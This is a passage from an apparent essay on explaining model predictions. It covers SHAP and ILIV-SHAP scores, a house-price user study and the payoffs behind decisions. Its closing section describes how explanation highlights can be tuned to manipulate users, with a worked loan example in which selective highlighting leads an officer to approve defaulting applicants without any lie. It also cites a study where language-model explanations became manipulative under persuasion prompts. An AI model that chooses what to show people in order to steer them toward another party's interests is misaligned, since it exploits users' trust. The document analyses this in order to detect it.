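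Suppose a model's average prediction is $180,000, and for a certain house it adds $30,000 for size and $30,000 for quality, giving $240,000. The true price of houses with this prediction averages $240,000, but an ideal agent who saw only people's guesses would predict $210,000. The agent adopts any prediction it receives, and its payoff is minus the squared error, with prices in thousands of dollars. Compared with predicting 210, predicting 180 has a value of −2,700 and predicting 240 has a value of 900. Whichever feature comes first adds 2,700 and the other adds 900, so each scores 1,800 when averaged over the two orders.

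If people had already taken size into account and missed only quality, the scores would still be equal. Features enter the formula only through the prediction, so the scores don't show which features people already use. To find that out, a researcher would have to compare each feature directly with people's decisions, as Guo, Wu and colleagues did with flickering faces in their deepfake study.

#### The house-price experiment

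Guo, Wu and colleagues tested the method with 421 online participants, who each guessed the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa. They then saw a model's prediction for each house and revised their guess. Four of the six features on the screen had ordinary names, such as the year of construction. The researchers disguised the other two, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled their values so that people could hardly use them.

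One model used all six features, and the other used only the four that people could read. The researchers added noise to the first model's inputs so that the two were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. One group of participants saw only the prediction, and a second also saw SHAP scores. A third group saw SHAP scores with highlights on the features whose ILIV-SHAP score was worth at least 25 cents of their bonus. The table shows how many percentage points participants' average error fell after they saw the model's advice, with 95% intervals.

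| Shown with the prediction | Model with all six features | Model with four readable features |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.96 (5.50 to 6.42) | 6.33 (5.90 to 6.76) |
| SHAP | 5.88 (5.47 to 6.28) | 6.22 (5.71 to 6.72) |
| SHAP and ILIV-SHAP highlights | 6.94 (6.50 to 7.38) | 5.31 (4.80 to 5.83) |

With the first model, which could add to what people already knew, people who saw the highlights improved by 1.06 points more than those who saw SHAP and 0.98 more than those who saw only the prediction. SHAP by itself did not help people with either model. With the second model, people who saw the highlights improved by about a point less than the other groups, perhaps because the highlights drew attention to features they had already considered. Averaged over both models, the highlights were no better than the prediction alone (6.1 points in each case), so a company would need to know that its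 model complements its users before adopting the highlights.

The evidence for the first model is also weaker than it looks. The reported tests (p = 0.002 against SHAP and p = 0.010 against no explanation) treat all 12 answers from each participant as independent. If answers from the same person had a pairwise correlation of just 0.1, the comparison with SHAP would no longer be significant after the correction for multiple tests. No group saw random highlights, which had raised accuracy in Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews.

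Guo, Wu and colleagues present their experiment as a proof of concept, in which they created the complementarity by disguising two features. A radiologist's blind spots are harder to identify than a feature deliberately labelled "Feature X", and she may know things that the model does not.

### What the methods require

Watson and Floridi suggest that Alice can simply rank the possible results of her actions, but a ranking is often not enough. If suing is worth 5 when she is right and −1 when she is wrong, she should sue if the chance of being right is above 17%. If those values are 1 and −5, the ranking is the same, but she should sue only if that chance is above 83%. Users may find it easier to describe their options. A lender could get most of the benefit in Anna and Ben's case by asking each of them which features they can change.

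ILIV-SHAP needs a payoff function and a set of past decisions made by people without the explanation. Guo, Wu and colleagues paid a separate group of participants to make these decisions. A hospital could use old records, but they would describe its average doctor, even though specialists and trainees miss different things. The records would also go out of date as doctors learned from the highlights.

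Neither method removes all of SHAP's faults, and Guo, Wu and colleagues acknowledge this about theirs. At x = 1, a small increase in x raises the output of the model x and lowers that of 3x − 2x², yet each method still gives both models the same score if the baseline is 0 and everything else is equal. Watson's method can avoid this if the user chooses a reference close to the change she is considering. ILIV-SHAP corrects some errors by accident. In the earlier example, SHAP gave the object in the picture a score of 0 and an irrelevant watermark −0.5. ILIV-SHAP would give the object 0.25 and the watermark 0, assuming squared error and an agent who adopts each prediction.

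### When explaining becomes manipulation

A program that predicts how a display will change someone's decision can serve whoever sets the utility function. If Horvitz and Barry's calculation used a shop's utility instead of the customer's, the result would be the display most likely to make a sale. Economists study this problem as Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender commits to a rule for revealing information to influence what a receiver does. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) applies the theory to programs that choose which features of a case a person sees, and considers both naive and sophisticated readers.

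In the loan example, the company that supplies the model can persuade the officer to approve bad loans without lying. Suppose 90 of 120 applicants will repay. As before, a repaid loan earns the lender 1 and a default costs 9, so the officer approves only if the chance of repayment is at least 90%. The company knows who will repay and earns a fee for every approved loan. It highlights something favourable in the files of all 90 good applicants and 10 of the bad ones. Exactly 90% of the highlighted applicants will repay, so an officer who understands the rule approves all 100. The lender earns 90 − 10 × 9 = 0, the same as if she had refused everyone. Highlighting only the good applicants would have earned it 90. If the officer naively trusted every highlight, the company could highlight all 120 files, and the lender would lose 180.

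*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) looks for explanations that do not lead people to make themselves worse off, and proves that explanations that recommend an action can be enough. The lender does not have to know how each applicant would react. This standard would protect Anna from paying down her card and getting refused again. It would not protect the lender from the model company, because an officer who understands the highlighting rule does no worse with the highlights than without them, even though the company keeps the benefit of its information.

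Even a display designed to improve a trainee's decisions might hide a true pressure reading because she would misinterpret it. She would make a better decision without knowing why, and would be helpless if the program's model of the engine were wrong. NASA's system let engineers call up any reading it had left out. Horvitz and Barry also describe highlighting data as more conservative than removing it.

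Experiments can detect manipulation if they measure more than whether people follow the advice. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive a language model's explanations were. It measured how often participants followed the model's predictions, how often the participants were right, and how well their confidence matched their accuracy. The prompts for extreme persuasion also produced exaggerated and manipulative language, so the experiment varied more than persuasiveness.

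Another check is whether the person would make the same decision if she knew everything the explanation's designer knew. Anna would still pay down her card, though she would stop at 37%. The loan officer would refuse the ten applicants who will default.
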